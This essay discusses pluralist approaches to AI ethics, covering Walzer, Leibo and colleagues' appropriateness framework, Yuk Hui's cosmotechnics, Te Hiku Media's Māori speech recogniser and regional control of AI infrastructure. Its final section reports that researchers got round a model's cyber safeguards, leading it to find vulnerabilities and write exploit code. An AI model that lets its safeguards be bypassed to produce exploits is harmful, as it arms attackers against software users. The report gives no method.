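The distinction between thick and thin morality comes from the American political philosopher Michael Walzer. *Thick and Thin* (1994) begins with his memory of seeing television footage of marchers in Prague in 1989 who carried signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". Walzer knew at once that they wanted an end to official lies and arbitrary arrests, and people almost anywhere could have marched with them. This is thin morality, the few abstract principles that many communities share. Once the old regime had gone, the marchers would have to decide how to run hospitals and schools, and Walzer did not expect their answers to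 match his. Those answers belong to a community's thick morality, its detailed code of duties, virtues and customs.

Walzer thought that people start with the thick morality of their own culture and notice the thin principles within it only on occasions like the march in Prague, when strangers find that their codes overlap. Leibo and colleagues conclude in the 2024 paper that people cannot easily tell which of their own principles are widely shared, since breaking a local custom feels just as wrong as breaking a rule that every culture has. Communities also punish people for breaking pointless rules in much the same way as for breaking important ones, so people cannot tell from the punishment either.

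If this is right, developers who try to write a neutral, minimal code for an AI system will probably include some of their own culture's customs without noticing. The 2024 paper applies this even to the goal of preventing AI from killing everyone, which seems as minimal as a goal can be but takes money that others would rather spend on caring for the sick or protecting what they hold sacred. The example shows that people disagree about how much to spend on the danger, but not that they disagree about the goal, because someone who would rather fund a hospital usually still wants to live.

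Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist, made a similar argument about democracy. In a 1999 essay she criticised philosophers who expect fair discussion to end in rational consensus. In her view every consensus leaves somebody out, and a democracy that hides this will drive the excluded towards violence or extremism. She argued that democracy should instead turn enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. She called this agonistic pluralism, from the Greek word for a contest. Her proposal also depends on some prior agreement, because adversaries must share a commitment to liberty and equality even though they disagree about what those words require.

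### A different question

Drawing on these writers, Leibo and colleagues ask how people who disagree can live together, which societies have had to work out for thousands of years. They prefer this question to "How do we align AI with human values?", which presupposes that there is one coherent set of human values to find. Members of a legislature who want opposite things can still pass laws if they follow the rules of debate and voting. People may obey a law they dislike because they think the process was fair, or out of fear, self-interest or habit. The law can work in all these cases without the people who obey it coming to agree.

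Leibo and colleagues propose replacing alignment with "appropriateness" and call their approach the appropriateness framework, which they set out in detail in 2024. Behavior is appropriate when it fits what a community expects of someone in a particular role and situation. Members of the community maintain these expectations by showing approval and disapproval. Some norms are explicit, like laws and proverbs, while others are implicit, like how close to stand to a stranger, and people follow them without being able to state them. Many norms are arbitrary, and all can change.

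On this account, an AI system fails when its behavior doesn't suit the setting. A slightly offensive joke may be fine from a program that helps comedians write but unacceptable from one that answers a bank's customers. Current systems often see only the words a user types, so they cannot tell whether that person is alone in a library or with friends in a casino. Their makers therefore choose a style acceptable in the strictest setting, and users everywhere get bland, corporate replies. Leibo and colleagues argue that even a system that could do every job perfectly would have to be bland if it had to behave the same way in all of them.

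The argument holds for a system with one fixed manner. But a single system with information about its setting could change its manner to fit, as people do when they go from a party to a funeral. The example therefore supports giving systems more of this information at least as much as it supports having many systems.

The 2024 paper adds a political argument. Any shared system offers only some options, so each design decision pleases some groups and disappoints others. A society can survive this if the disappointed groups still feel that they belong to it. If one design serves the whole world, the same groups may be disappointed every time and have no other system to switch to.

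### Four design principles

Leibo and colleagues recommend four principles, which are easier to judge when applied to the son's decision about whether to move his mother into a care home.

Contextual grounding means giving the system information about its setting, including the region, the user's social role, local customs, recent events and the time of day. The system would then know which country the mother lives in, and whether her son is asking alone or on behalf of the whole family. The obvious risk is to privacy. Leibo and colleagues suggest processing such data on the user's own device or in secure hardware. They follow the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who holds that privacy means information flows in ways that suit the setting in which people shared it. By that standard, a doctor may pass the mother's medical history to a nurse, but a care-home company may not use it to sell her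 a room.

Under community customisation, the groups that use a system help set its norms, within limits that the wider society imposes. A Catholic charity and a patients' rights group in the same city could each offer the son an adviser with its own defaults. The argument is therefore about communities in general, and a region is only one kind. A mother who disagrees with her community's defaults would need some protection from them, which the principle does not provide by itself.

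The third principle, continual adaptation, requires systems to keep learning from approval and disapproval after their release, because norms change. Mask-wearing became a norm within weeks during the COVID-19 pandemic. A norm can also collapse suddenly when many people who privately dislike it discover that others do too. But a system that learns from approval can learn a community's prejudices as well as its norms. Leibo and colleagues cite research which found that women volunteer for unrewarding office tasks, and are asked to do them, more often than men. An AI care adviser that learned what families find appropriate might learn to suggest that the daughter give up her job.

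Polycentric governance divides decisions among overlapping centres of authority. The son could choose some settings, the charity and the company that runs the platform could each choose others, and a regulator could overrule them on matters of law. The idea owes much to the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and forests. The 2024 paper gives an older example, medieval Iceland, which had an elected "law speaker" to recite the law and settle disputes about what it was, but no executive to enforce it. Victims had the right to prosecute the people who wronged them and could hire others to collect what they were owed.

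### One base model with many branches

These principles do not require every community to train a model from scratch. Leibo and colleagues describe an arrangement in which one company provides a general base model and maintains basic safeguards for everyone, while other developers adapt the model's standards for appropriate behavior to their own users.

The branches can share all their hardware. A hospital in Hanoi and a charity in Ohio could run two versions of one model on the same chips in the same data centre. A country could follow all four principles while buying everything beneath the behaviour rules from abroad. Anyone who wants domestic chips or data centres therefore needs another argument, such as that a foreign supplier might cut off access.

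The arrangement also brings back a problem that Leibo and colleagues raised themselves. If people who write a minimal code tend to import their own thick morality, the provider of the base model will do so when it writes the common safeguards. Even a rule against helping with violence requires somebody to decide whether it covers ritual slaughter, hunting or an armed uprising against a dictator. Local developers can change what the branches do, but this decision would apply to every branch. Dividing authority over the branches doesn't help unless somebody outside the company also has a say in the safeguards.

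### Several ideas of a good life in one system

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues apply the same four principles more ambitiously in *Positive Alignment* (2026). They argue that most alignment research is "negative", meaning it tries to stop AI systems from causing harm, and they want to add the positive aim of helping people flourish. The group includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity. Krier also worked on the quilt paper.

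People disagree about what flourishing is. Laukkonen and colleagues sort the main theories into four families. A good life might consist of pleasure and satisfaction, of getting what one wants or would want on reflection, of having certain things that are good for anybody (such as friendship and knowledge), or of exercising virtues like courage and practical wisdom. Aristotle, Confucian thinkers and Buddhists also give different accounts of it. Laukkonen and colleagues want systems to "represent multiple conceptions of the good" instead of choosing one, and to be able to reason about what a person gives up by following one over another.

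For the son, such a system would do more than list the answers that reasonable people give. It might point out that the care home would keep his mother safe but cut her off from the neighbours who are central to her daily life, and that keeping her at home would require a sacrifice he may come to resent. It would also take account of aims he has chosen for himself, such as being a more patient son. Laukkonen and colleagues insist that users and communities choose these aims, because a system that pushed people towards a good life they had not chosen would be paternalistic.

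Laukkonen and colleagues collect several ways of building plural AI. Developers could include more writing from different ethical traditions in the training data. They could also connect a base model to small models that each represent one community, and add new ones without retraining the base. Laukkonen and colleagues imagine a market in such additions, where a parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. For testing, they point to MoReBench, a set of moral problems with scoring criteria written by experts. The criteria cover how clearly and consistently a model reasons across five ethical frameworks, and no single verdict counts as correct.

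Laukkonen and colleagues also want more diversity at the base than Leibo and colleagues require. If one institution trains the only base model, they argue, its values pass through a "chokepoint" before any community can adapt them. They prefer several base models that different groups help to shape. This deals with the problem of the common safeguards better than a single one does, but training several models costs far more. The proposal is a research programme, and nobody has yet shown that a system built this way helps people live better by their own standards.

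### Would ideal reasoners still disagree?

The Axiom of Rational Convergence is about people who have unlimited time and no biases. No such people exist, so disagreement among real people cannot refute it. Leibo and colleagues cite research by Taber and Lodge on motivated political reasoning, the habit of finding arguments for what one already wants to believe. This is especially weak evidence against the axiom, because the axiom is about people without that bias. A defender of convergence could cite the same research to explain why people have not agreed yet.

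Nobody has watched ideal reasoners agree either, so the lack of evidence affects both sides. Philosophers perhaps come closest to the right conditions, with training, time and a shared literature. They have argued about what it means to flourish for more than two thousand years and, as Laukkonen and colleagues point out, have not reached a consensus. This counts somewhat against convergence, though philosophers have biases too, and some of the disputes may simply be hard to resolve.

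Berlin's argument is better suited to the question because it does not depend on anyone making a mistake. If mercy and severity are both real goods and no scale ranks them, more information will not produce a ranking. But ideal reasoners might then agree that there is no ranking, and so converge on value pluralism. They could share that moral theory without agreeing on how to live or on one set of defaults for AI.

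Leibo and colleagues also make a more modest proposal, which holds up well, to treat disagreements as lasting whether or not they would eventually be resolved. People who use AI over the next few decades will still be arguing about ethics, even if they would agree in a million years. Developers have to serve them as they are, and the possibility of eventual convergence gives a company no authority to impose its own guess at the result now.

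Treating disagreement as permanent has a drawback, however. Eighteenth-century abolitionists could have accepted slavery as a lasting difference between communities, and they were right not to. Leibo and colleagues allow that better information and discussion can settle some disputes, and would reserve conflict management for disputes that come from incompatible values. But nobody can reliably tell the two kinds apart in advance. The sensible course is to keep arguing while keeping the peace, and their framework offers much more help with keeping the peace than with arguing.

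### Do rationalists hold the axiom?

Defenders of Yudkowsky object that the axiom misdescribes him, because his machine would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. The 2024 paper quotes his definition in full, including the condition that it applies "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere". The 2025 paper quotes the beginning of the same sentence and replaces the condition with "etc". A reader who knows only the shorter quotation would think Yudkowsky expected everyone to agree.

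In Yudkowsky's story about the al-Qaeda programmers, the fundamentalists and the atheist have reason to accept the same procedure, though neither side knows what it would produce and they need not agree on what it should produce. Leibo and colleagues misread this story too, saying that the two sides discover they share a single extrapolated volition.

Many rationalists also believe something close to the opposite of the axiom. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal. If every rational mind arrived at the correct values, there would be much less reason to fear a highly intelligent machine. Someone could accept this thesis and still think that human beings, with their common biology, would agree in the end. Still, the axiom fits Yudkowsky less well than it fits the moral realists who expect good reasoners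 to find the same moral truths.

The appropriateness framework does supply one good answer. If the builders of the machine that measures where wishes cohere cannot tell their own thick morality from the thin part, they may find agreement where there is none. The care-home adviser that treats the mother's own choice as decisive could be an example, since its designers might sincerely believe that everyone would agree on reflection. This is a serious problem for any attempt to carry out Yudkowsky's proposal, though it does not make the proposal incoherent.

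The difficulty also has limits, because people can compare their morality with others' by travelling, reading and arguing, and anthropologists do so professionally. Leibo and colleagues themselves refer to thin moral principles as universally shared, and if they can recognise some principles as shared, other people can too.

### Slavery and other atrocities

Suppose a community considers slavery essential to its culture and asks for a version of an AI system that helps owners find people who have escaped. An approach based on respecting local norms seems to give developers no reason to refuse. Leibo and colleagues (2024) acknowledge the underlying problem. They note that people in many past societies considered slavery appropriate, and deny that "appropriate" means "morally good".

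Leibo and colleagues replied in 2025 that their view does not mean "anything goes". Societies that protect pluralism usually depend on widely held procedural rules and on the condemnation of extreme acts, such as war crimes. They say people in particular political systems, such as liberal democracies, defend these principles because coexistence would break down without them, and they do not regard the principles as timeless values. In the branching arrangement, the wider society's limits and the base model's safeguards would presumably block the slave owners' request.

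The request would then fail, but for the wrong reason. Slavery is wrong because of what it does to the people enslaved, whether or not it threatens anyone's coexistence. Permitting it can even help keep the peace among everyone else. In the Missouri Compromise of 1820, when about 1.5 million people were enslaved in the United States, Congress admitted one state that allowed slavery and one that did not, and divided much of the western territory between the two systems. The bargain managed conflict among free citizens rather well, and helped hold the country together for more than thirty years.

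Leibo and colleagues could answer that living together includes the slaves, and that they want collective flourishing, which is more than peace. Both answers are reasonable, but they depend on the principle that every person counts, which a slaveholding society rejects. Leibo and colleagues cannot call that society mistaken unless they treat the principle as more than a local norm. The same difficulty arises with one of their own examples, the federal enforcement of school desegregation after *Brown v. Board of Education*, which they mention as a case in which coercion kept a rule in force. The government was right to override the norms of white Southern communities because of justice for Black children, and a concern for stability alone would not have supplied that reason.

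Leibo and colleagues describe their view as "pragmatism in the face of value pluralism". But they also call morality a contingent human construction that reflects no deeper reality, which is not what Berlin usually meant by pluralism, since he thought the conflicting goods were real. That claim does not by itself make them relativists, since people can construct a standard and apply it to everyone. However, they offer no standard outside particular political systems by which to condemn a stable society that practises slavery.

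Rorty answered this kind of complaint when he defended Berlin against the philosopher Michael Sandel. Berlin had ended his 1958 lecture by praising people who know that their convictions are only relatively valid and stand by them anyway, an idea he took from the economist Joseph Schumpeter. Sandel asked why anyone should stand by such a conviction. Rorty replied that Sandel was assuming a better kind of validity, one that doesn't depend on time and place, and that no such validity exists. He was right that people who hate cruelty do not need a proof before they oppose it, but the same reply works equally well for a slaveholder who stands by his own convictions. If neither side can be mistaken, only one side's victory can settle their dispute.

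Walzer's account deals with atrocities better than Leibo and colleagues' use of it does. He denied that thin morality is the foundation of thick morality, but he thought it was real enough to act on. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he gave great weight to a community's right to run its own affairs, but argued that foreign armies may sometimes intervene to stop massacre or enslavement. A chatbot's refusal needs far less justification than an invasion, so thin morality can certainly justify that too.

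Laukkonen and colleagues come closer to this position. They suggest starting from values that recur in many cultures, such as bodily safety, the ability to form relationships and some control over one's own life. They admit that some political traditions rank these below stability or ideological purity, and they conclude that AI should rest on values that at least leave room for liberty and pluralism. Where values directly conflict, they accept that designers must make a moral choice. They do not claim this choice is neutral, and a theocratic government would reject it.

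Leibo and colleagues could adopt a short list of universal prohibitions without changing any of their four principles. Communities would still customise their systems, and the systems would still adapt to local norms, but no branch could help to enslave anyone. Leibo and colleagues would have to give up the claim that AI ethics can do without universal values, but they would gain a reason for refusing the slave owners that does not depend on what their neighbours will tolerate.

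## The case that technology itself can take different forms

Leibo and colleagues would let each community rewrite a model's rules but would leave the model unchanged. The philosopher Yuk Hui, who studied computer engineering in Hong Kong and now teaches in Rotterdam, thinks the technology itself can differ between cultures. He argues that a culture's picture of the universe affects what its tools are for and what counts as using them well, so it is a mistake to treat technology as one neutral thing to which each society adds its own values. If he is right, regions could build different kinds of machine, as well as chatbots that follow different rules.

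### Cosmotechnics and technodiversity

Hui (2016), in *The Question Concerning Technology in China*, defines cosmotechnics as "the unification between the cosmic order and the moral order through technical activities". The cosmic order is how a culture thinks the universe is arranged, and the moral order is how it thinks people should live. A technical activity unites them when doing it well also means living rightly and in keeping with the order of the universe. In Hui's example, Chinese medicine, physicians describe the body with the terms that Chinese cosmology uses for everything else, such as yin and yang, so treating a patient means restoring a harmony that extends beyond the patient.

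Hui uses "technodiversity" to mean a plurality of technologies that embody different understandings of the world. He introduced the term in an earlier book and made the idea a political programme in *Machine and Sovereignty* (2024). He compares technodiversity to biodiversity, which people have to maintain and a single spreading species can destroy.

On this account, modern Western technology is also a cosmotechnics. It rests on what the anthropologist Philippe Descola calls naturalism, the belief that human culture stands apart from nature and may master it. To describe the consequence, Hui draws on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who thought that modern technology makes people see everything as "standing-reserve", a stock to measure and use. They see a river, for example, as a supply of electric power. Hui would say that engineers hold this cosmology even if they feel they have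 none.

*Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics* (Hui, 2017) retells the story of the butcher Pao Ding from the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic. A good butcher changes his knife once a year because he cuts through tendons, and a bad one changes it every month because he hacks at bones. Pao Ding has used the same knife for nineteen years because he passes the blade through the gaps between the joints. He credits this to the Dao, or "way", rather than to his skill or his knife. The duke listening to him replies that he now knows how to live. For Hui, the story shows a culture in which nobody can perfect a technique by perfecting the tool.

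The story is less distinctively Chinese than it looks, since Socrates also praises cutting at the natural joints and warns against the clumsy butcher in Plato's *Phaedrus*. But Socrates is explaining how to divide a subject into its proper parts, while the duke hears a lesson about living. The two cultures put the same observation to different uses, which gives Hui some support, though neither use required a different tool.

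### Hui's antinomy

Hui presents his problem as an antinomy, Immanuel Kant's term for two contradictory claims that each seem to have a good argument behind them. The thesis is that technology is a human universal, since people everywhere extend their bodies with tools and store their memories outside their heads, for instance in writing. The antithesis is that technology is not universal, because a particular cosmology always enables and constrains it, so there are many cosmotechnics rather than a single technology.

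The thesis draws on the French anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan, who distinguished technical tendencies from technical facts. The invention of the wheel is a tendency, which can be expected of human beings in general, while whether the wheel has spokes is a fact that depends on local accidents. *Machine and Sovereignty* quotes his explanation that the sabre's many shapes depend on the available material, the weapon's use, local styles of fencing and traditions of taste. Hui admires this work but doubts that local circumstances alone, without cosmology, can explain all the variety or the different pace of invention in different places.

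Both sides of the antinomy can be true if they are about different things. Hui accepts that tools extend the body everywhere. He denies that people everywhere have understood tools in the same way, and says that technics as certain European philosophers define it never existed in China. In Greek myth, for example, the Titan Prometheus steals fire from the gods for human beings, whereas in Chinese myth, ancient sages such as Shennong, the "divine farmer", teach people agriculture and medicine out of benevolence rather than rebellion.

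Under this resolution, however, Hui still has to show that technology itself differs. Two peoples can tell different stories about the origin of the plough and still use the same plough, so he needs cases in which a cosmology changes what people make or how they work. *Cosmotechnical Difference in Architecture and Urbanism* (Perera and Koh, 2025) gives a good example from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss. The Bororo of Brazil lived in circular villages whose plan was both a building technique and part of their religion, so converting them to Christianity meant moving them into settlements laid out in straight lines.

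The discovery of artemisinin shows that a medical tradition can guide the search for a drug without limiting who it works for. In 1971 the Chinese scientist Tu Youyou was looking for a malaria drug among traditional remedies. A fourth-century handbook included instructions to soak sweet wormwood in water and wring out the juice. Tu guessed from this that heat was destroying the active ingredient, so she extracted it at a low temperature. The resulting drug cures people whether or not they know anything about Chinese cosmology. Ordinary trials showed that it worked, and their results would have been the same anywhere. Hui's view is plausible as a claim about which technologies people look for and what they want from them, but much less plausible as a claim that a technology works only for people who share its cosmology.

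### Against a single timeline

In 1957 Mao Zedong called on China to catch up with the United Kingdom and overtake the United States. Hui thinks slogans like this assume what he calls a global "axis of time", on which every society is ahead of or behind every other. The expected end point is now the singularity, when machines surpass human intelligence and humans can no longer control progress.

Hui rejects this picture partly on historical grounds. Western technology spread to China and Japan largely because it allowed Western powers to defeat them. Losing to better guns does not show that a society was at an earlier stage of the winner's development. Hui also objects to histories that rank civilisations by how advanced their devices were, because the ranking assumes that everyone was attempting the same thing. This objection goes too far if it rules out all comparison, since people who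 want to cross an ocean can tell which ship is better, though having better ships does not put a society ahead in everything.

He also expects that if technology can follow only one path, countries will only be able to race each other along it, and the race will end in war or ecological ruin. He thinks it would make no important difference if China or Russia led instead of the United States.

After China lost the Opium Wars, many nineteenth-century Chinese reformers hoped to adopt Western technology while preserving Confucian ethics. The official Zhang Zhidong summed up this policy in 1898 as Chinese learning for the foundation and Western learning for practical use. Hui thinks it failed because the reformers had a very limited understanding of technology. Railways and modern armies needed new schools, laws and habits of timekeeping, and these changed the Confucian foundation. In his interview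 *Singularity Vs. Daoist Robots*, he says that China's modernisers went on to embrace the Western meaning of technology as a set of tools for dominating everything else. If he is right, a country that adds its own behaviour rules to someone else's base model may be repeating the reformers' mistake.

Hui himself raises the serious difficulty that a place which leaves the common track may lose a war to a neighbour that stays on it, so it may have to build the same weapons as everyone else. He answers that if people go on thinking this way, they can imagine no future except self-destruction, and that human beings are free to renounce a technology. This is a good reason for all countries to renounce a technology together, as most did with germ weapons in a 1972 treaty, but it offers little help to a small country whose neighbour has not done so.

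### The pluriverse and decolonial AI

The Colombian anthropologist Arturo Escobar also wants more than one future, but he starts from small communities. In *Designs for the Pluriverse* (2018), he takes up the Zapatista rebels' hope for "a world where many worlds fit" and calls such a world a pluriverse. He thinks people who live differently may inhabit different worlds, not just hold different opinions about the same one. He describes a father and daughter paddling a dugout canoe along a river in Colombia's Pacific rainforest. Escobar sees in this scene a way of life in which the river, the tides, the forest and the people's ancestors all depend on one another. A developer might see two poor people who need a road, but building one could destroy that way of life.

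Escobar holds that people design tools and the tools then shape the people. He therefore wants communities to design their own tools, a practice he calls autonomous design. Hui would agree with most of this, but his usual examples are whole civilisations with a written philosophy, while Escobar's are villages and social movements. Hui is also more doubtful that anyone can recover an older way of life, because he thinks modern technology has changed indigenous understandings of nature so much that they can hardly be restored.

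In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) focus more on power. They examine coloniality, the patterns of domination that outlasted colonial rule, and want AI researchers to put the people harmed by innovation at the centre of their work. One of their examples is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tested its methods on elections in Nigeria and Kenya before using them in richer countries.

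They recommend three tactics. The first is a "critical technical practice", in which engineers question the assumptions of their field while they build. The second is "reverse tutelage", in which researchers in powerful institutions learn from the people they usually set out to teach. The third is to form new political communities based on solidarity between those who make AI and those who live with its effects.

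In *On the Persistence of the Non-modern*, Hui criticises the Argentine-Mexican philosopher Enrique Dussel and most postcolonial writers for neglecting technology. This criticism doesn't apply to Mohamed, Png and Isaac, who ask engineers to change how they work. They could fairly reply that Hui neglects power. A Chinese AI inspired by the Dao could depend on badly paid workers to label its data and still meet the definition of cosmotechnics.

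### What could be different in an AI system

None of these writers describes a complete alternative to today's AI, but their arguments suggest several places where one might differ.

Its objective could be different. Developers usually train an assistant to please the person typing, who in the care-home case is the son. An assistant for a society that treats the care of parents as a family decision might have the whole family as its user. It could ask the mother and each of her children separately what they want and show them where they disagree, and it would succeed only if all of them could accept the plan. New rules would not be enough to build this, because developers would have to collect ratings from groups and train the system on them.

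Hui has tried something similar with social media. In work that *Machine and Sovereignty* cites, he and the computer scientist Harry Halpin objected to Facebook's assumption that society is a collection of connected individuals. They proposed a network built around groups that form to carry out a project together.

A different architecture is harder to find, but the Soviet Union once had one. Setun, a computer that Moscow State University engineers completed in 1958, used three digits (minus one, zero and one) instead of the usual two. It worked well, and a factory made about fifty. Its designers chose three digits to save on parts, not because of Russian cosmology. Setun shows that computing had more than one workable form, which is a weaker claim than Hui's.

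Hui also questions the current method of building AI. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui* reports that he told a Dutch magazine in July 2026 that larger datasets will not automatically make machines more knowing. He compared them to Funes, a character in a Jorge Luis Borges story who remembers every detail he has seen but can hardly form a general idea. Funes puzzles over why a dog seen from the side should have the same name as that dog seen from the front. The comparison is unfair to language models, which form general patterns and can answer questions that appear nowhere in their training data. Hui may still be right that they lack some kind of knowledge, but the comparison does not show what kind, or which architecture would supply it.

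Data practices and institutions are easier to change. Hui notes that many outside programmers contributed to Google's Android while it was an open-source project, but that Google still decides which phones can install the updated version. Publishing the code did not give those programmers a say in what happened to it, and a different institution would have to give them one.

### Te Hiku Media and the Māori language

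Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster owned by several iwi (tribes) in the far north of New Zealand, has built an AI system with its own data practices and its own institution. The broadcaster has decades of recordings of elders speaking te reo Māori, the Māori language, which many of them learned before English became dominant in their communities. Its staff wanted to transcribe the archive so that learners could search it. There were far too few fluent speakers to do this by hand, so the staff decided to build a speech recogniser.

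A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with text. It takes a short slice of sound and estimates which letter the speaker is producing. Developers train it to reduce its errors, as they do with a language model. A recogniser for Māori has to distinguish vowel length, which English spelling does not mark, because *keke* is a cake and *kēkē* is an armpit.

In 2018 the broadcaster Te Hiku asked Māori speakers to read sentences aloud on a website. In ten days about 2,500 people recorded some 200,000 phrases, roughly 300 hours of speech. People took part readily because they knew Te Hiku and shared its aim of keeping the language alive. Its first model got about 86 per cent of words right. Nvidia, which supplied tools and chips for later versions, reported in 2024 that they reached 92 per cent for Māori and 82 per cent for speech that mixed Māori with English. The later figures come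 from a supplier, and accuracy varies with the recordings used in the test.

Te Hiku did not publish the recordings, and it turned down an offer from Lionbridge, an American company, to pay for Māori speech by the hour. It treats the recordings as *taonga*, treasures that the community inherits and must protect, and releases data under a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Users must respect Māori values, keep to what the speakers consented to, and pass the benefits back to Māori. Te Hiku's leaders argue that making all data open mostly helps companies that already have the money and computers to exploit it. They also criticised OpenAI for training its Whisper speech recogniser on Māori audio from the web without asking the people it came from.

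This is close to what Hui means by cosmotechnics. Te Hiku used a Māori idea about what people owe their ancestors and descendants to decide who could contribute, who could use the result and on what terms. But it built its first model with DeepSpeech, free software from the American non-profit Mozilla, which had based it on a design by researchers at the Chinese company Baidu. An English-speaking company could have used the same architecture. Te Hiku also benefited from an openness that it does not offer others. It has a reason to treat voice recordings differently from software, because the recordings contain the voices of people's relatives, but the project would have been much harder if Mozilla had not shared its code.

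### Why Chinese and American models look alike

The leading language models in China and the United States are variations on one architecture, the transformer, even though the two countries have different philosophical traditions and governments, and both have many good engineers. When researchers in one country find a more efficient version, researchers in the other can adopt it within months without adopting the first country's philosophy. If cosmology shaped technology deeply, we would expect the two countries' models to differ more.

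Hui replies that this similarity is the problem. China's modernisers adopted the Western idea of technology long before language models existed, so Chinese companies now compete with Western ones on the same terms and arrive at the same designs. This explanation fits the history, but it makes his theory hard to test. If he counts different designs as evidence of technodiversity and similar designs as evidence that a monoculture has suppressed it, no discovery about AI systems could count against his theory.

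Some of the similarity comes from hardware. During training, a transformer can process all the words of a passage at once, which suits graphics chips that do many calculations in parallel. The computer scientist Sara Hooker calls this kind of advantage the "hardware lottery", in which a research idea may win because it fits the available chips, even if another idea is better in itself. This supports Hui's argument a little, because the common path is not necessarily the best one. But chips work the same way in Beijing as in California, so an alternative would have to come from new hardware or new mathematics. A cosmology might inspire someone to look for these, though AI has no example yet.

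### Which culture, and whose version of it?

Hui denies that by "Chinese cosmotechnics" he means that China has a single way of thinking. He says he is not "substantializing tradition", that is, treating it as a fixed essence to defend, and he distinguishes his project from that of the Russian nationalist Aleksandr Dugin. He does not reject modern technology either. He describes how Chinese thinkers repeatedly revised the relation between Dao and Qi (here the word for utensils, not the one for vital energy) in response to crises.

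But he asks every non-European culture to "systematize" its own cosmotechnics, and somebody has to decide what goes into the system. In another story from the *Zhuangzi*, an old gardener refuses a labour-saving device for drawing water because he thinks that people who use cunning machines acquire cunning hearts. The Mohists, a rival school, prized usefulness and were experts in defending cities against siege engines. Both views are authentically Chinese, and they would lead an AI developer in opposite directions. A scholar may have a good argument for choosing one over the other, but he can't settle it by appealing to Chinese culture.

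A government that made the choice could do more harm, since it could present its own preferences as the national cosmology. Hui warns against nationalism and says a locality might be a city or a village. But in her *Review of Yuk Hui's Machine and Sovereignty*, Tan finds that his approach still has problems with sovereignty, given the "iron-grip" nation-states have on politics. States control the power grids, borders and much of the money that any large alternative would need.

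### What an engineer could do with the idea

An engineer may accept all of this and still not know what to build. Hui admitted in 2017 that his writing was not yet enough for a programme, and his later work is mostly a history of ideas. A philosopher need not supply blueprints, and the concept of standing-reserve had none either. But Hui claims that different technological futures are possible, and the natural way to support that claim is to give an example.

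Te Hiku's system, the best example so far, has an ordinary architecture but an unusual owner. It suggests that an engineer should begin by asking whom the system serves, what the data means to the people who gave it, and who can refuse requests to use it. The answers can change the objective, the dataset and the licence, all of which a small organisation can control. So far they have not changed the model's mathematics, and Te Hiku's staff did not need different mathematics.

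## The case for regional control of AI infrastructure

Te Hiku could refuse requests for its recordings because it held them. It did not control the chips and tools it got from Nvidia, and an organisation that rents its whole model from a foreign company controls even less. A ministry or hospital can adapt someone else's model well and still lose it if the owner, or the owner's government, withdraws access.

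Supporters of regional control want more than adaptation for three reasons: security of access, self-government, and fit with local languages and institutions. Each reason calls for control of different layers of the AI stack, so a country that confuses the reasons may spend its money on the wrong layers.

### Access, self-government and fit

If a country relies on a closed AI model on foreign servers, the supplier can change the model, raise the price or switch it off. Security of access is therefore a reason for the country to control whatever a supplier could withhold: a copy of a capable base model, a data centre to run it in, and enough chips and power. The country does not need to train the model itself, because a downloaded copy of an open-weight model keeps working whatever its maker does later, though it will become outdated. A contract with a second supplier under a different government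 might also be enough. This argument applies regardless of what the model says about ethics or family life.

Self-government means that people have a say in the decisions that govern their lives. AI systems will decide loans, diagnoses and welfare claims, according to an editorial in the Hindustan Times. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that dependence on American or Chinese AI would expose a country's cultural and political systems to decisions made elsewhere. Suppose a welfare office uses a foreign model to screen claims, and the owner changes how the model treats doubtful cases. Some people lose their benefits, and nobody they can vote for made the decision. To prevent this, the country needs to control governance, behaviour rules and the applications in its public offices, and to have enough access to the base model to check that the model follows the rules. Owning the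 chips would not help, because a model running on domestic hardware can still follow a foreign company's rules.

Fit is a reason to control data and applications, and sometimes to train a base model. Nguyen cites PhoGPT, a small open model that Vietnamese developers trained from scratch on 102 billion tokens (pieces of words) of Vietnamese news, legal texts, books and medical journals. Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026) claims more generally that countries need AI specific to their history and culture. But a foreign company with good local data could supply much of this, so fit is the weakest of the three reasons for ownership. It is stronger for languages whose speakers are few or poor, which a foreign company has no commercial reason to serve well.

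A country can have some of these goods without the others. An American company might offer Vietnam a model that worked perfectly in Vietnamese, under an unbreakable fifty-year contract. Vietnam would have access and fit, but its people would have no say over the model's rules.

### The June 2026 access restrictions

Secure access to AI was mostly a hypothetical concern until the summer of 2026. On 9 June the American company Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners, who used it to find and fix weaknesses in software. Anthropic had recently announced that it was extending Mythos access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries (Winter-Levy, 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*).

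On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department, which administers export controls. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it had to stop all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff, from using Fable 5 and one other model. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

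The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, reported that many less capable models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) gives the administration's version, which is that Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously.

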